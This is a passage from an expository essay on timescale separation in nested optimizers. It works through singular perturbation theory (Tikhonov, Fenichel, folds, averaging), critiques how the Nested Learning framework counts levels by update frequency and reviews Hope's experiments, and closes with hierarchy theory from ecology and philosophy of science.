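4. Follow the slow variable. It approaches $c$ at rate $\varepsilon$, and $w$ goes with it.

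The equation from step 3 is the reduced equation. It no longer contains $w$. To see how good it is, take $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 0$, and start with $\theta = 1$ and $w = 0$:

| Time $t$ | $w$ | $\theta$ | $\theta$ from the reduced equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.631 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.372 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
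| 200 | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.135 |

The reduced equation's error in $\theta$ never exceeds 0.01, but at the start it puts $w$ at 1 when $w is really 0. The boundary layer is the initial period, very short on the slow timescale, in which the fast variable catches up. In this run $w$ began exactly where the outer objective is lowest. The inner optimizer then moved $w$ almost all the way to 1, and $w$ took hundreds of time units to come back.

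### Tikhonov's theorem

Andrey Tikhonov proved in 1952 that this procedure works for a large class of nonlinear systems. *The Dynamics of Slow Manifolds* (Verhulst and Bakri, 2007) gives the full theorem, which requires several conditions. For every frozen $y$, the fast equation must have an equilibrium $x = \varphi(y)$ that changes continuously with $y$ and is isolated from any other equilibria. This equilibrium must be asymptotically stable, meaning that a fast state that starts close enough to it stays close and eventually converges to it. The stability must be uniform, so that "close enough" is the same distance for every $y$. The starting value of $x$ must lie in the basin of attraction, the set of states from which the fast equation leads to $\varphi(y)$. Both the full and the reduced equations must have unique solutions.

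Let $y_0(\tau)$ be the solution of the reduced equation $dy/d\tau = g(\varphi(y), y, 0)$ on any fixed interval of slow time from 0 to $T$ where that solution exists. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, the true $y$ tends to $y_0$ over the whole interval, and the true $x$ tends to $\varphi(y_0)$ at every time after 0. The limit for $x$ excludes time 0 because of the boundary layer.

The uniformity condition has a history. According to Lobry, Sari and Touhami (1998), in *On Tykhonov’s theorem for convergence of solutions of slow and fast systems*, Tikhonov thought he had proved that it follows from the other conditions whenever $y$ ranges over a closed and bounded region. It doesn't. Take the fast equation

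$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x(x - y)(x - 2y)$$

with $y$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The state $x = 0$ is asymptotically stable for every one of these values. But when $y$ is positive, any $x$ above $y$ moves to $2y$ instead. At $y = 0.01$, a nudge from 0 to 0.011 is enough to send the system to a different equilibrium. The safe distance shrinks to nothing as $y$ approaches zero, even though at $y = 0$ itself the fast state returns from anywhere. Later statements of the theorem simply assume uniformity.

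The same equation shows that the settled state need not be unique. When the fast equation has several stable equilibria, the starting value of $x$ determines which one $x$ reaches, and the reduced equation depends on that equilibrium. For a nested optimizer, this would mean that one setting of the outer parameters can have several inner solutions, each with its own slow drift.

Tikhonov's result covers only a fixed interval of slow time. If the slow variable drifts forever, a 1% error in its speed produces an error in its position that grows without bound. Lobry and colleagues prove that the approximation holds for all time if the reduced equation has an asymptotically stable equilibrium and the slow variable starts in its basin, as $\theta$ does in the toy system. Frank Hoppensteadt had given more general conditions for unbounded time, but Lax, Seliger and Walcher (2016), in *A coordinate-independent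 version of Hoppensteadt’s convergence theorem*, consider them hard to apply to concrete systems and give ones that are easier to check.

Like the Simon–Ando theorem, Tikhonov's theorem concerns a limit, but a network in training has one learning rate, not a series of them tending to zero. The mathematician Vladimir Arnold thought the small parameter more or less artificial, since the same behaviour occurs in every system close enough to the one with the slow variables frozen. Lobry and colleagues take up his remark and prove a version of the theorem in those terms. Their version also allows small changes to the functions $f$ and $g$, so the systems needn't differ only in the small parameter. It still doesn't show whether a particular system is close enough.

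*Emergent Higher-Order Structure from Fast Adaptive Networks*, a 2026 paper on fast–slow networks, gives the length of the boundary layer, which is the time a trajectory needs to come within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ of its slow path. On the slow clock, this time is $\varepsilon\,|\log \varepsilon|$, up to a constant factor. If that factor is 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the time is about 0.046, or 4.6 units on the fast clock. This fits the toy system, where $w$ and $\theta$ are within 0.01 of each other by time 5.

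### Fenichel's theorem

The settled states of the fast equation, where $f(x, y, 0) = 0$, form a curve or surface called the critical manifold. In the toy system it is the line $w = \theta$. The system doesn't stay on this line. When $w = \theta$, $w$ is stationary but $\theta$ is still drifting towards $c$, so a moment later they differ. Tikhonov's theorem guarantees that the system stays near the critical manifold. Neil Fenichel asked whether there is another surface nearby that the system stays on exactly.

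Fenichel showed in 1979 that a slow manifold exists if the critical manifold is normally hyperbolic. If $x$ is moved slightly from its settled value while $y$ is held fixed, the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x$ determines how the displacement changes. Normal hyperbolicity requires that none of this matrix's eigenvalues has a real part of zero at any point of the manifold, so every small displacement shrinks or grows exponentially. In the toy system the matrix is the single number $-1$ everywhere, so the condition holds. Verhulst and Bakri add the more general requirement that motion towards or away from the manifold be faster than the drift along it, which is true when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

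Take a closed and bounded piece $M_0$ of the critical manifold that is normally hyperbolic. Then for every sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ there is a smooth surface $M_\varepsilon$, the slow manifold, with these properties:

- It lies within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ of $M_0$.
- It is locally invariant, so a system that starts on it can leave only across its edge.
- The motion on it approaches that of the reduced equation as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero.
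- It attracts or repels nearby states in the same way as $M_0$.

(There is usually more than one such surface, though they are extremely close together.)

Local invariance sounds like a modest property, but as Jones explains, it is what allows one to study the slow variables alone. On the slow manifold, $x$ is a function of $y$, say $x = h_\varepsilon(y)$. Substituting this function into the slow equation gives

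$$\frac{dy}{d\tau} = g(h_\varepsilon(y),\, y,\, \varepsilon),$$

which contains no separate fast variables. The slow variables therefore form a level in the strict sense, with their own law of change, and on the slow manifold that law is exact. The approximation comes in when one replaces $h_\varepsilon$, which is usually unknown, with the settled value $\varphi$.

Fenichel's conditions, unlike Tikhonov's, don't require stability. They allow the fast variables to move away from the slow manifold as well as towards it, and $y$ still follows an exact law on a manifold that repels nearby states. But hardly any starting state would follow that law for long. The relevant case for dividing a real system into levels is therefore an attracting slow manifold, for which all the eigenvalues of $\partial f/\partial x$ have negative real parts.

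### The slow line and where it vanishes

For linear systems the slow manifold is easy to find. As *Timescale disparity and the reduction of the chemical master equation* (2026) notes, it is just the slow eigenspace, the set of directions that belong to the slow eigenvalues. In the toy system, look for motions in which $w - c$ and $\theta - c$ both change as $e^{\lambda t}$. The two equations then become

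$$\lambda (w - c) = -(w - c) + (\theta - c), \qquad \lambda(\theta - c) = -\varepsilon (w - c).$$

According to the left-hand equation, $w - c = (\theta - c)/(1 + \lambda)$. Putting this into the right-hand one gives

$$\lambda^2 + \lambda + \varepsilon = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{-1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4\varepsilon}}{2}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the solutions are $-0.990$ and $-0.0101$, so the relaxation rates differ by a factor of 98. The slow one belongs to the line

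$$w - c = 1.0102\,(\theta - c).$$

This is the slow manifold of the toy system. It differs from the critical manifold $w = \theta$ by about 1% of the distance to $c$, which is the order-$\varepsilon$ gap in Fenichel's theorem. The slope exceeds 1 because the inner parameter $w$ lags behind $\theta$ as $\theta$ moves towards $c$, so $w$ is always slightly further from $c$. In the table above, $w$ is 0.923 and $\theta$ is 0.913 at time 10.

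Fenichel's theorem holds for "sufficiently small" $\varepsilon$ without a number attached. In the toy system we can just increase $\varepsilon$ and see what happens:

| $\varepsilon$ | Relaxation rates | Ratio | Slope of the slow line | Shortfall of the reduced rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 and 0.0101 | 98 | 1.010 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.887 and 0.113 | 7.9 | 1.127 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.724 and 0.276 | 2.6 | 1.382 | 28% |
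| 0.25 | both 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| above 0.25 | complex eigenvalues | none | no slow line | none |

The last column compares the true slow rate with the reduced equation's rate, which is $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the fast and slow rates merge, and so do their corresponding lines. Above that value the square root is imaginary and the system spirals in towards its equilibrium. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\theta$ again starts at 1 and $w$ at $c = 0$, $\theta$ reaches $c$ at about time 4.7. But $w$ is still at 0.13, so $\theta$ overshoots $c$ and has to come back. The two parameters never settle into a constant ratio, so there is no longer any line along which one merely follows the other.

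The value 0.25 follows from the equations and doesn't depend on the unit of time. If the inner parameter relaxed at rate $k$ and the outer equation had coefficient $m$, the two rates would merge at $m = k/4$ in any unit. The value does depend on how the two optimizers interact. If the outer optimizer used $\theta$ instead of $w$, so that $d\theta/dt = -\varepsilon(\theta - c)$, the rates would be exactly 1 and $\varepsilon$. The system would then not spiral at any value of $\varepsilon$, because a spiral requires feedback from the inner parameter to the outer one.

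The equations don't determine how large the ratio of the fast rate to the slow rate must be to justify treating the system as two levels. If $\mu$ is the true slow rate, then $\mu(1 - \mu) = \varepsilon$, so the reduced equation underestimates the slow rate by a fraction of exactly $\mu$. Someone who can tolerate a 1% error in that rate needs the fast rate to be at least 99 times the slow one, while someone who can tolerate 10% needs a factor of only 9. Someone who only wants to know where $\theta$ ends up can use the reduced equation at any positive $\varepsilon$, because it always gives the correct final value. These three people can reasonably disagree about whether to treat the same system as two levels.

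The merger can't serve as the cut-off either, for the same reason that Bousquet and Slotine's critical coupling can't. At $\varepsilon = 0.24$ a slow line still exists, but the rates are 0.4 and 0.6, so there is hardly a gap between them.

### Folds and loss of stability

In the toy system the fast equation is equally stable everywhere. In nonlinear systems its stability often varies, and the slow drift can carry the system to a point where the fast equilibrium loses its stability or disappears, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

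The standard example is the Van der Pol oscillator, originally a model of an electrical circuit. In suitable variables, its equations on the slow clock are

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{dx}{d\tau} = y + x - \frac{x^3}{3}, \qquad \frac{dy}{d\tau} = -x.$$

The fast equation is gradient descent on the objective $x^4/12 - x^2/2 - yx$, so one can also think of $x$ as an inner optimizer and $y$ as a slow variable that tilts its objective. When $y$ is near zero, the objective has two valleys separated by a ridge. The critical manifold is the curve $y = x^3/3 - x$, which is stable where $|x| > 1$ (the valleys) and unstable where $|x| < 1$ (the ridge).

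Suppose the system starts at $x = 2$ in the right-hand valley. As $y$ falls, $x$ slowly decreases to 1. There the valley disappears, and $x$ jumps to the only remaining equilibrium, at $x = -2$. Then $y$ rises, $x$ slowly increases to $-1$, and the system jumps back to $x = 2$. Each slow leg lasts about 0.81 units of slow time, while the jumps take almost none. Someone who observed only one leg would find a clean slow manifold and could predict the system well until the jump.

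The points where the curve turns back, at $x = \pm 1$, are folds. At a fold $\partial f/\partial x$ is zero, so normal hyperbolicity fails and Fenichel's theorem doesn't apply. Near a typical fold one can write the equations in the simplified form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 - y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\varepsilon .$$

The left half of the parabola $y = x^2$ attracts the fast variable and the right half repels it. On the attracting half the relaxation rate is $2|x|$, which falls to zero at the fold, so the fast variable is no longer fast near there. Jardón-Kojakhmetov and Kuehn describe a method that magnifies the region around the fold to follow the slow manifold through it. They report that the manifold emerges at a distance of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ from where the simplest picture would put it. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ this is 0.01, ten times the usual order-$\varepsilon$ error, and the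 ratio grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Trajectories that arrive close together still leave extremely close together, so the jump is predictable, but it can't be derived from the reduced equation.

Sometimes a system passes a fold without jumping, at least for a while. If the slow equation is changed to $dy/dt = \varepsilon x$, the parabola $y = x^2 - \varepsilon/2$ becomes an exact solution of the full system. A state on it moves steadily to the right, through the fold and out along the half that repels nearby states. Mathematicians call such trajectories canards. They need fine tuning, because if the slow equation is $dy/dt = \varepsilon(x - \omega)$, the attracting slow manifold connects to the repelling one at only one value of $\omega$, which is zero in this system.

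A less delicate kind of delay occurs in a model that Verhulst and Bakri discuss, in which prey multiply quickly and predators slowly. For a given number of predators, the prey settle at a level they can sustain. If predators increase beyond a certain point, that level vanishes and the prey crash almost to zero. The predators then slowly starve. Once there are few enough predators for the prey to recover, the state with no prey becomes unstable. But the prey are by then so scarce that they take a long time to grow back to visible numbers, and meanwhile the system looks as though it were still on a stable slow manifold. Verhulst and Bakri describe this as a delay in the loss of stability.

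### Fast variables that never come to rest

The fast variables considered so far settle to an equilibrium, but many fast variables don't. For example, the hidden state of a network with frozen weights keeps changing as long as inputs arrive. Such a system can still have a slow level if the fast motion has a steady average effect. The method of averaging probably began with Lagrange's work on the slow changes in the orbits of planets, according to *Synchronization and averaging in partially hyperbolic systems with fast and slow variables* (2024). A planet's orbit changes over times much longer than a year, and to a good approximation the changes depend only on the gravitational pull averaged over each revolution.

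Suppose a pair of fast variables $(x_1, x_2)$ always ends up circling at radius 2, and that the slow variable obeys $dy/dt = \varepsilon(x_1^2 - y)$. Over one revolution $x_1^2$ averages 2, so the averaged equation is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \varepsilon(2 - y),$$

and $y$ approaches 2, with a ripple of size about $\varepsilon$. It is important to average the effect and not the state. The average of $x_1$ itself is zero, and putting that into the slow equation would wrongly send $y$ to zero.

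Deghat, Ahmadizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Closeness of Solutions for Singularly Perturbed Systems via Averaging*, prove a general result of this type. They assume that the fast variables converge exponentially to a bounded set, such as a cycle, whenever the slow variables are frozen. They define the averaged law as

$$g_{av}(y) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T g(x(s), y, 0)\, ds,$$

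where $x(s)$ is the fast motion with $y$ held fixed, and they require the limit to be the same for every starting value of $x$. Their proof cuts time into windows that are short on the slow clock and long on the fast one. Within each window $y$ hardly moves, while $x$ goes round often enough for its average to take hold. If the averages converge quickly enough, the error over a fixed stretch of slow time is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 0.1, up to a constant, which is a much weaker guarantee than the order-$\varepsilon$ bound for variables that settle to rest.

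The fast motion can even be chaotic. *Synchronization and averaging in partially hyperbolic systems with fast and slow variables* covers a case in which the fast variables follow a deterministic law but affect the slow ones much as random noise would. The average over all fast states again replaces the detailed motion.

Averaging requires the fast variables to have a single long-run pattern. If the pair of fast variables could end up circling at radius 2 or at radius 4, depending on where it started, then $x_1^2$ would average either 2 or 8 and there would be two slow laws. *On the study of slow-fast dynamics* (2023) examines the corresponding problem for random fast processes. When such a process has several possible long-run distributions, the slow motion in the limit depends on the fast starting point, and it is random even if the slow equation contains no noise. The slow variables then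 have no single law that holds for every fast starting point, however wide the gap in speed.

### Three or more speeds

The reduction can be repeated for longer chains of nested optimizers. Each round holds all but the fastest variables fixed, lets the fastest settle, and substitutes their settled values into the remaining equations. This leaves a smaller system with its own fastest variables, to which the same steps apply. Lobry and colleagues note that Tikhonov's original paper already covered systems with several small parameters, on the condition that the ratio between each one and the next also tends to zero. The timescales must therefore be well separated at every step, not just between the fastest and slowest variables.

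Fenichel's theorem took longer to extend to several speeds. Pedro Cardin and Marco Antonio Teixeira produced a version that *Algorithmic Reduction of Biological Networks With Multiple Time Scales* (2020) applies to networks of chemical reactions. The speeds of successive groups are 1, $\delta_1$, $\delta_1\delta_2$ and so on, where each $\delta$ is small, and the settled states form a chain of sets, each inside the one before. *Coordinate-independent singular perturbation reduction for systems with three time scales* (2019) builds on the same work and removes the need to sort the variables into fast and slow beforehand. Three speeds produce three nested sets only if the system that remains after the fastest variables settle has its own set of settled states. *Geometric Blow-Up for Folded Limit Cycle Manifolds in Three Time-Scale Systems* (2022) gives this as a requirement for applying the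 theory of nested critical manifolds to the system it studies.

A third optimizer turns the toy system into an example. Let the outer target $c$ move as well, so as to bring $w$ to a final value $d$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -(w - \theta), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\varepsilon_1 (w - c), \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = -\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 (w - d).$$

If both small parameters are 0.01, the three optimizers form three levels, with relaxation rates of 0.990, 0.0100 and 0.000101, each about a hundred times the next. The inner parameter $w$ converges to $\theta$ first, which brings the system onto the plane $w = \theta$. Then $\theta$ converges to $c$, which restricts the system to the line $w = \theta = c$, and finally all three move slowly along the line to $d$.

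If $\varepsilon_2$ is raised to 0.5 and $\varepsilon_1$ stays at 0.01, the fastest rate is still 0.990, so $w$ settles almost as before and one can still eliminate it. But the other two eigenvalues become $-0.0050 \pm 0.0050i$, so $\theta$ and $c$ spiral in together. There are still three optimizers, each with its own equation and target, but dividing them by relaxation rate now gives only two levels.

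## The view that levels are counted by updates

Relaxation rates are hard to find in a real network, which may have no equilibrium for its variables to relax to. The training program usually fixes how often each part changes, so that frequency is much easier to find. Nested Learning, the framework of Behrouz and colleagues, ranks the parts of a learning system by it.

The framework treats a model and its training as a single set of optimization problems. Each problem has its own objective, parameters and stream of data, which the paper calls a context flow. The data for a network's weights are the training examples, while the data for the optimizer that adjusts those weights are gradients the network produces. On this view, a network's architecture and its training algorithm are the same kind of thing, which is why the paper's subtitle calls architecture an illusion.

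### Update frequency and nested systems

Definition 2 in the paper takes one update step over one data point as the unit of time. The update frequency $f_A$ of a component $A$ is the number of times $A$ changes per unit of time. A component can be a set of weights, a quantity the optimizer stores, or an attention block. $A$ is faster than $B$, written $A \succ B$, if

- $f_A > f_B$, or
- $f_A = f_B$, and computing $B$'s state at time $t$ requires $A$'s state at time $t$.

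If neither component is faster, they have the same frequency and can share a level. For example, the optimizer Adam keeps one running average of the gradients and another of their squares. Both change after every sample and neither is computed from the other, so Behrouz and colleagues put them on the same level.

(The paper numbers its levels in both directions. The definition gives higher numbers to lower frequencies, but the worked examples call the lowest-frequency level the first. "Outer" and "inner" avoid the problem.)

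Definition 3 then describes a nested system as $K$ ordered levels. Level $k$ consists of one or more optimization problems

$$\left(\mathcal{L}_i^{(k)},\ \mathcal{C}_i^{(k)},\ \Theta_i^{(k)}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the objective, $\mathcal{C}$ the data, and $\Theta$ the set of values the parameters may take. Each parameter changes by gradient descent on its own objective:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t;\, x_{t+1}).$$

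The paper writes this step as a small minimization, with a stray minus sign that would turn descent into ascent. It later relaxes the requirement to also allow a component to go directly to the solution of its problem.

The paper acknowledges that Definition 3 doesn't require one problem to depend on another. Two unrelated networks that train side by side on different schedules would form a nested system with two levels, though neither sets the conditions under which the other works. The paper treats the links between levels as a separate design choice. An outer problem can supply an inner problem's starting weights, as in MAML, or generate its weights directly, or the two can share a gradient.

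### Gradient descent, momentum and attention

The simplest example in the paper is a single layer of weights $W$ trained by plain gradient descent. Only $W$ changes, so there is one level.

Momentum adds a second. Instead of following the latest gradient $g_t$, the optimizer accumulates gradients in a variable $m$ and moves the weights by that amount:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta g_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - m_{t+1}.$$

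Behrouz and colleagues point out that the left-hand equation is itself a step of gradient descent on the objective $-\langle m, g_t\rangle$, which decreases as $m$ grows in the direction of the gradient. The objective's derivative with respect to $m$ is $-g_t$, so a step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta g_t$ to $m$.

The momentum and the weights both change once per example, so their order depends on the tie-break. Computing $W_{t+1}$ requires $m_{t+1}$, but computing $m_{t+1}$ requires only the old weights, so momentum is the inner level and the weights are the outer one.

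Linear attention also gives two levels. Three weight matrices turn each token $x_t$ (a word or part of a word) into a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. The layer stores what it has read in a matrix $M$ and uses the query to read from it:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = M_t q_t.$$

The update to $M$ is a gradient step of size 1 on the objective $-\langle M k_t, v_t\rangle$. Over a sequence of $L$ tokens, $M$ changes $L$ times and the three weight matrices change once. Their frequencies are therefore $L$ and 1, so the tie-break is not needed.

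If the three weight matrices are trained with momentum, the definition gives three levels: $M$, the momentum and the weights. The paper calls this a two-level problem, then describes the outer level as itself a two-level procedure. The number of levels depends partly on whether one counts the optimizer's internals.

In an ordinary Transformer, the paper assigns attention a frequency of infinity and the feed-forward blocks a frequency of zero. (Feed-forward blocks process each token separately and store much of what the model learned in training.) The zero describes a trained model, whose weights no longer change. The infinity is not really a count, because standard attention doesn't improve a stored estimate step by step. For each query, it takes a weighted average of the stored values, which is the exact solution of a small regression problem. Counting how often attention produces a new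 solution would give once per token, the same as for linear attention.

### Experiments with more levels

Behrouz and colleagues built Hope to include parts with update frequencies between zero and infinity. One part is a modified version of Titans, an earlier design whose memory changes as it reads and prioritizes surprising inputs. In Hope, this part also learns to adjust its own update rule. The other part, the continuum memory system, is a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. According to Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning*, Titans has only two levels of parameter updates, while Hope can have "unbounded levels".

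The most direct test of the number of levels used translation. A model read material on two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated phrases from each into English. The comparison was between ordinary in-context learning and versions of Hope with one, two or three additional levels. When the model had only one language to learn, every version of Hope did at least about as well as in-context learning. When it had to learn both in sequence, in-context learning fell back almost to what the model knew from pre-training. Hope improved with each added level, and with three it nearly recovered the scores that in-context learning had reached on single languages. (The paper plots these scores but doesn't list them.)

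More levels also helped with questions about long documents, including 200 questions on fictional patient records, and with finding several facts hidden in a long text. The same experiments varied the lowest update frequency, but the paper's account of the results is unclear. It states that performance falls as the lowest frequency rises, but it also recommends a lowest frequency of "2K" over "512" because it is more efficient. Fewer updates would be more efficient, so these figures look like numbers of tokens between updates. If so, performance rises with the lowest frequency.

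Another comparison better isolates the effect of the continuum memory. The researchers trained two models from scratch, a Transformer and Hope-Attention, which is a Transformer with the continuum memory in place of its feed-forward blocks. Both models then had to retrieve items from texts of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, in six versions of the task. In the easiest version, finding a passkey, Hope-Attention scored 100% at every length and the Transformer scored between 76% and 89%. In the other five versions, across the three lengths, Hope-Attention scored higher in eight comparisons, lower in six and the same in one, and no difference exceeded 3.3 points.

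The researchers also changed one component of Hope at a time and measured perplexity (how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better) and accuracy on reasoning tests:

| Change to Hope | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.24 | 58.1% |
| Remove the continuum memory | 13.04 | 57.3% |
| Move the key projection to the slowest level | 13.77 | 56.9% |
| Move the value projection to the slowest level | 13.90 | 55.1% |
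| Move the query projection to the slowest level | 12.19 | 57.4% |
| Remove weight decay | 13.71 | 57.2% |

The projections produce keys, values and queries. Moving one to the slowest level stops it from changing while the model processes input, so these rows come closest to isolating the effect of a component's level. Moving the key or value projection makes Hope do worse on both measures. The query result is puzzling because the paper's equations already keep that projection fixed, so it isn't clear what changed in this row.

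Weight decay, which shrinks stored values slightly at every step, is not a level, but removing it raises perplexity more than removing the whole continuum memory does. So we can infer little about whether a component forms a level from how much it contributes to performance.

I would also be careful with the size of Hope's advantage. With 1.3 billion parameters, its average on standard language tests is 1.2 points above that of Titans in the longer version of the paper, but only 0.4 points above it in the shorter version that Behrouz and colleagues published at NeurIPS.

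The experiments support the claim that letting parts of a network change at different intervals can be useful. They can't show that a network divides into levels by itself, because the designers chose the intervals. Adding a level also adds weights that can change during reading, and this extra capacity might explain some of the gain. Giving every block the same interval and keeping everything else equal would test this, but the comparisons in the table remove the continuum memory altogether.

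### Frequent changes and fast changes

Update frequency does not measure the size of each change. Suppose two parameters each descend the objective $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and change at every step, one with a learning rate of 1 and the other with a learning rate of 0.001. The first reaches its minimum in one step. The second shrinks by 0.1% per step, so its relaxation time is about 1,000 steps. Both have an update frequency of 1 and neither depends on the other, so counting updates puts them on the same level.

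Components with different frequencies can also have nearly the same speed. In the continuum memory, a block that changes once every 100 steps applies the sum of the gradients from those steps. On the same objective, with a learning rate of 0.001, such a block goes from 1 to 0.900 after 100 steps, while a block that changes at every step reaches 0.905. The first block is slightly faster even though it updates 100 times less often. The low-frequency blocks in Hope therefore relax slowly only if something else, such as a lower learning rate, slows them.

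Behrouz and colleagues do not include learning rates in Definition 2, although they are aware that the rates matter. They note that a learning rate close to zero keeps a block near its starting state however often it is updated. They also mention other researchers who gave an optimizer a longer memory by controlling a learning rate instead of delaying updates.

Update frequency measures something that relaxation rates leave out. A block that updates every 1,000 steps can't respond to anything between updates, whatever its learning rate. It is exactly constant during that time, so treating it as a constant when analyzing the faster parts involves no approximation. A gap in relaxation rates makes the slow part only nearly constant. Dividing levels by frequency also requires no cut-off, because any difference in frequency separates two levels. However, this puts blocks with update intervals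 of 500 and 501 steps on different levels, which hardly anyone would want.

Momentum shows how far the two measures can come apart in a standard optimizer. In practice momentum decays, so that

$$m_{t+1} = 0.9\,m_t + \eta g_t .$$

With a decay factor of 0.9, roughly the last seven gradients contribute half of the momentum and the last 44 contribute 99%. (The paper gives 6 and 43, apparently leaving out the current gradient.) Now let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}hW^2$, where $h$ measures how steeply it curves. The relaxation rates depend on the product $\eta h$:

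| $\eta h$ | Levels by update count | Relaxation rates per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.104 and 0.00101 | 103 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.094 and 0.0112 | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 2 | both 0.053, with oscillation | 1 |

The update count is two in every row, but the rate gap varies. In the first row the gap is wide, and momentum settles long before the weight has moved much. In the last row momentum and the weight oscillate together, and neither follows the other. The loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions, so a single optimizer with two updates could have a clear rate gap in some directions and none in others.

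Without decay, as in the paper's first momentum example, the weight would circle its minimum forever and there would be no relaxation rates to compare. The matrix $M$ in linear attention has a similar problem. Its objective has no minimum, so $M$ just accumulates what it reads, and a disturbance to it never fades. By update count $M$ is the fastest part of the model, but it doesn't relax at all. (Many later versions include a forgetting factor, which does make old contributions fade.)

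### What the tie-break measures

When two components have equal update frequencies, the tie-break ranks them by dependence, which may be unrelated to speed. In the two-parameter system from the previous section, $w$ follows the target set by $\theta$ and relaxes about 98 times as fast as $\theta$. Suppose we simulate this system in steps of 0.1 time units. If the program computes both new values from the old ones, neither parameter needs the other's new value, so they share a level. If it updates $w$ first and uses the new $w$ to update $\theta$, then $w$ counts as faster. If it updates $\theta$ first and uses the new $\theta$ to update $w$, then $\theta$ counts as faster, although it relaxes far more slowly. All three programs have the same relaxation rates to within about one part in a thousand.

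Dependence also adds levels in deep networks. The second attention layer of a Transformer works on the output of the first, so it needs the first layer's current state at every token. The two layers have the same frequency, so the tie-break, read literally, puts each attention layer on its own level, and a network with 96 attention layers would have 96 levels of attention. Behrouz and colleagues can't have meant this, because they describe Transformers as having two levels and present levels as a dimension separate from layers. But I don't see anything in the definition that rules it out.

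The ordering was meant partly to give each model a unique representation, and the tie-break doesn't always achieve that either. Suppose momentum trains the first layer of a network and plain gradient descent trains the second. The tie-break ranks the momentum as faster than the first layer's weights. The second layer's weights have the same frequency as both, and updating them doesn't require the current state of either, so they could share a level with the momentum or with the first layer's weights.

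One could keep the decomposition into optimization problems and drop the ranking by frequency. In February 2026, the host of a seminar by Behrouz was most excited by a formula that describes an architecture as an objective plus an optimization method, with no term for frequency. The choice of objective is also open to question. Many of the models that Nested Learning builds on store information by learning to map keys to values. According to an online course on Nested Learning, researchers who developed that approach for networks that train while they read have since asked whether the key–value objective was needed. Replacing that objective would change what the inner problem optimizes but could leave every update frequency unchanged.

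## The view that levels depend on the question asked

Nested Learning gives either two or three levels for the same trained attention layer, depending on whether one counts the optimizer's internal variables. Several ecologists and philosophers of science would expect this, because they think the right way to divide a system depends on the question being asked about it. In their view, one system can have several correct divisions, none of which serves every purpose.

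### The observer's choice of scale

Hierarchy theory grew partly out of Simon's work, and ecologists took it up in the 1980s. In *Hierarchy* (2017; first edition 1982), Allen and Starr use it to narrow a study to the entities and connections that matter for a particular research question.

In a summary of the theory's principles for the ISSS, a society for systems research, Allen (1998) wrote that anyone who observes a system has chosen a scale of observation in space and time and a criterion that separates the system from its background. The same person can count as a human, a primate, an organism or the host of a parasite, and belongs to a different level under each description.

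Parasites also show how the two choices can conflict. A population is by definition a collection of organisms, so it ranks one level above the organism. But a population of skin parasites is much smaller than its host, and to someone observing at the parasites' scale, the host is the landscape they live in. The host therefore ranks below the population by definition but above it by scale. Allen calls the ordering by definition "levels of organization" and the ordering by scale "levels of observation".

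Allen lists five grounds for placing one level above another. The upper level may provide the context for the lower one, constrain it, change more slowly, have members that hold together more strongly, or contain the lower level. (Stronger bonds at higher levels would reverse Simon's order, in which the smallest things have the tightest bonds, so that item may be a mistake.) These grounds often agree, but they don't have to. An army contains its soldiers, but a general only commands them, and Allen calls the general's command a non-nested hierarchy. Despite their name, nested optimizers are also non-nested in this sense, because a network's weights constrain its hidden states but aren't made of them.

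Allen describes hierarchy theory as largely a theory of observation. He writes that much of the work in biology is anti-realist or at least "reality-agnostic", meaning it leaves open whether the hierarchies ultimately exist. In *Hierarchy Theory*, Ahl and Allen also put the observer at the centre and suggest that many scientific findings may be uncertain because researchers asked inadequate questions.

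A realist can accept that observers choose the scale but deny that they choose what they find there. Potochnik and McGill describe a study by the ecologist John Wiens that illustrates this, though they draw a different conclusion from it. Over distances of about 10 metres, each of two bird species was less abundant where the other was more abundant, because they competed for nesting sites. Over about 10 kilometres, their numbers rose and fell together, because both preferred coniferous forest.

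Kolasa (2005), another ecologist, gives observers no role. He holds that hierarchy arises whenever subsystems interact to form a system whose new properties are more than the sum of the parts' properties. This would make hierarchies real, but it presupposes that we already know which parts make up a subsystem, so it offers little help to an observer who has to choose how to group the parts.

### Orderings that disagree

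Potochnik argues in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* that size, speed and composition give orderings that overlap only "partly and haphazardly". If so, the choice of scale and criterion can change how things are ordered.

In one of her examples, the solder in a single joint of an old lead water pipe creeps, deforming very slowly over the years. When enough joints have weakened, the whole water system can fail suddenly. The small process is slower than the large one, the opposite of what Simon found among molecules and atoms. In another example, a gene complex that contributes to a trait evolves far more slowly than the trait develops in any one organism, so the part again changes more slowly than the whole. Potochnik and McGill conclude that the rate of a change depends more on the type of change than on the size of what changes.

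The weights of a network are in much the same position as the gene complex, because they are part of the network but change far more slowly than its response to an input does.

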